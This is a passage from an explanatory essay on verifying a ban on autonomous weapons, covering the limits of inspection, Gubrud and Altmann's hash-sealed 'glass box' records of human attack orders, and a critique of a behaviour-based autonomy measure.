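A state might also want to know whether other states are keeping their promises. Not every arms agreement provides a way to check. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because they may offer a large military advantage, and because a permitted weapon can differ from a forbidden one only in a software setting.

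| What the inspector examines | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and computer | That the hardware could support target selection | Whether the software is installed |
| Cockpit or radio link | That a person can control the weapon | Whether a person has to |
| Installed software | Which modes that machine has that day | What the army installs tomorrow |
| Tests and exercises | That an autonomous mode exists, if the army uses it | That no such mode exists |
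| Records of an attack | Whether someone ordered it | Whether that person understood the situation |

Gubrud (2014) argues in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that an inspector may reasonably infer that a weapon with neither a cockpit nor a radio link is meant to operate autonomously. But the inspector can't conclude that a weapon needs a person just because it has one of them.

Inspecting the software directly would be difficult even if states allowed it. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones, 100 of which have a forbidden mode. An inspector who examines 100 drones at random has about a 36% chance of missing every drone that has the mode, even if the mode is easy to recognise in the code. States are also unlikely to let inspectors see their code. Türkiye insisted in September that nobody should read the GGE's report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

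Gubrud and Altmann call it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option. They expected large development and testing programmes to be hard to hide. That is plausible for swarms meant to attack major weapon systems, but less so for small drones, whose makers can test much of the software on recorded video.

### Sealing the record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose verifying that a person ordered each attack, instead of trying to prove that a weapon could never attack alone. Their scheme relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes the file even slightly, its hash no longer matches. The scheme would work roughly like this:

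1. The operator and the responsible commander have personal keys, and the weapon doesn't work without them.
2. The control console records what the operator sees, the commands, and video of the operator's hands and screen.
3. When the operator orders an attack, a device calculates a hash of the record up to that moment and stores it with the time. The inventors call the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
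4. A second glass box on the weapon records when it fires, and receives the code from the console.
5. An international organisation collects the codes during inspections, while the state keeps the records themselves.
6. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record and checks it against the code.

If a drone fires at 14:03:20, a command at 14:03:12 is consistent with human control, but one at 14:03:25 came too late to have caused the shot. The codes reveal no tactics or source code, so the scheme avoids the kind of disclosure Türkiye objects to. Gubrud adds that inspectors might also check some attacks at random, which would be valuable because outsiders may never learn enough about an attack to become suspicious.

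The scheme suits vehicles that return to base, because a munition that destroys itself on impact also destroys its glass box and leaves only the console's record. Suppose a pilot marks a lorry, the link then fails, and the drone hits a different lorry. The console will still hold a properly sealed record of a human command, and an inspector who saw only that record would wrongly conclude that a person had chosen what the drone hit. For Harpy, an inspector could use the console's record to prove who ordered the launch, but not who selected the radar, since no person did.

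A hash also shows only that nobody altered the record later, not that the record was true to begin with. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Even a true record may show a hurried officer approving whatever the computer proposed. A record from the battery that shot down the Tornado would have passed the test, because the crew did give the order. It would have been more useful to the board of inquiry, by preserving the false missile symbol on the display.

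Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to make a real decision without relying on a machine's assessment or on processed data. That standard is too strict, because no one could run an air defence from raw radar echoes. Requiring a second source that doesn't depend on the same computer would be more practical, and the sealed record could show whether the commander had consulted it.

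### Measuring autonomy from behaviour

If a state refuses inspections, others can still watch its weapons in use. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* proposes a way to estimate autonomy from what a machine does, without knowing its goals or design. An observer records the machine's actions as a sequence, compares them with a table of what a human operator would do, and counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. A larger count, called the edit distance, means a higher level of autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5.

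For example, suppose a human pilot would turn left, fly straight, turn right and dive. A drone that does the same has a distance of 0, which puts it at level 1. If it turns right before flying straight, matching the pilot's sequence takes two replacements, so its distance is 2, which puts it at level 2.

The proposal has no experimental support and has a basic flaw as a test of control. A nervous human who zigzags would score higher than software trained to fly like a human pilot, which would score 0. The procedure also discards any action missing from the human table and ignores details such as the speed of a turn, so it could miss the best signs that a machine is flying. Because it gives only a minimum level, a score of 1 rules nothing out.

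However, a drone's behaviour can be good evidence that its software selects targets, though not that a pilot does. Suppose jamming cuts a drone's radio link at noon, a lorry drives into the area at ten past and the drone then hits it. No pilot can have marked that lorry on the screen. If this happens repeatedly, accident is an unlikely explanation and the software is probably selecting targets. The method requires reliable times for the jamming and the lorry's arrival, which an army under attack may have but an outside inspector usually won't. If the lorry was already there at noon, a pilot could have chosen it before the link was cut, and the drone's behaviour can't show whether one did.
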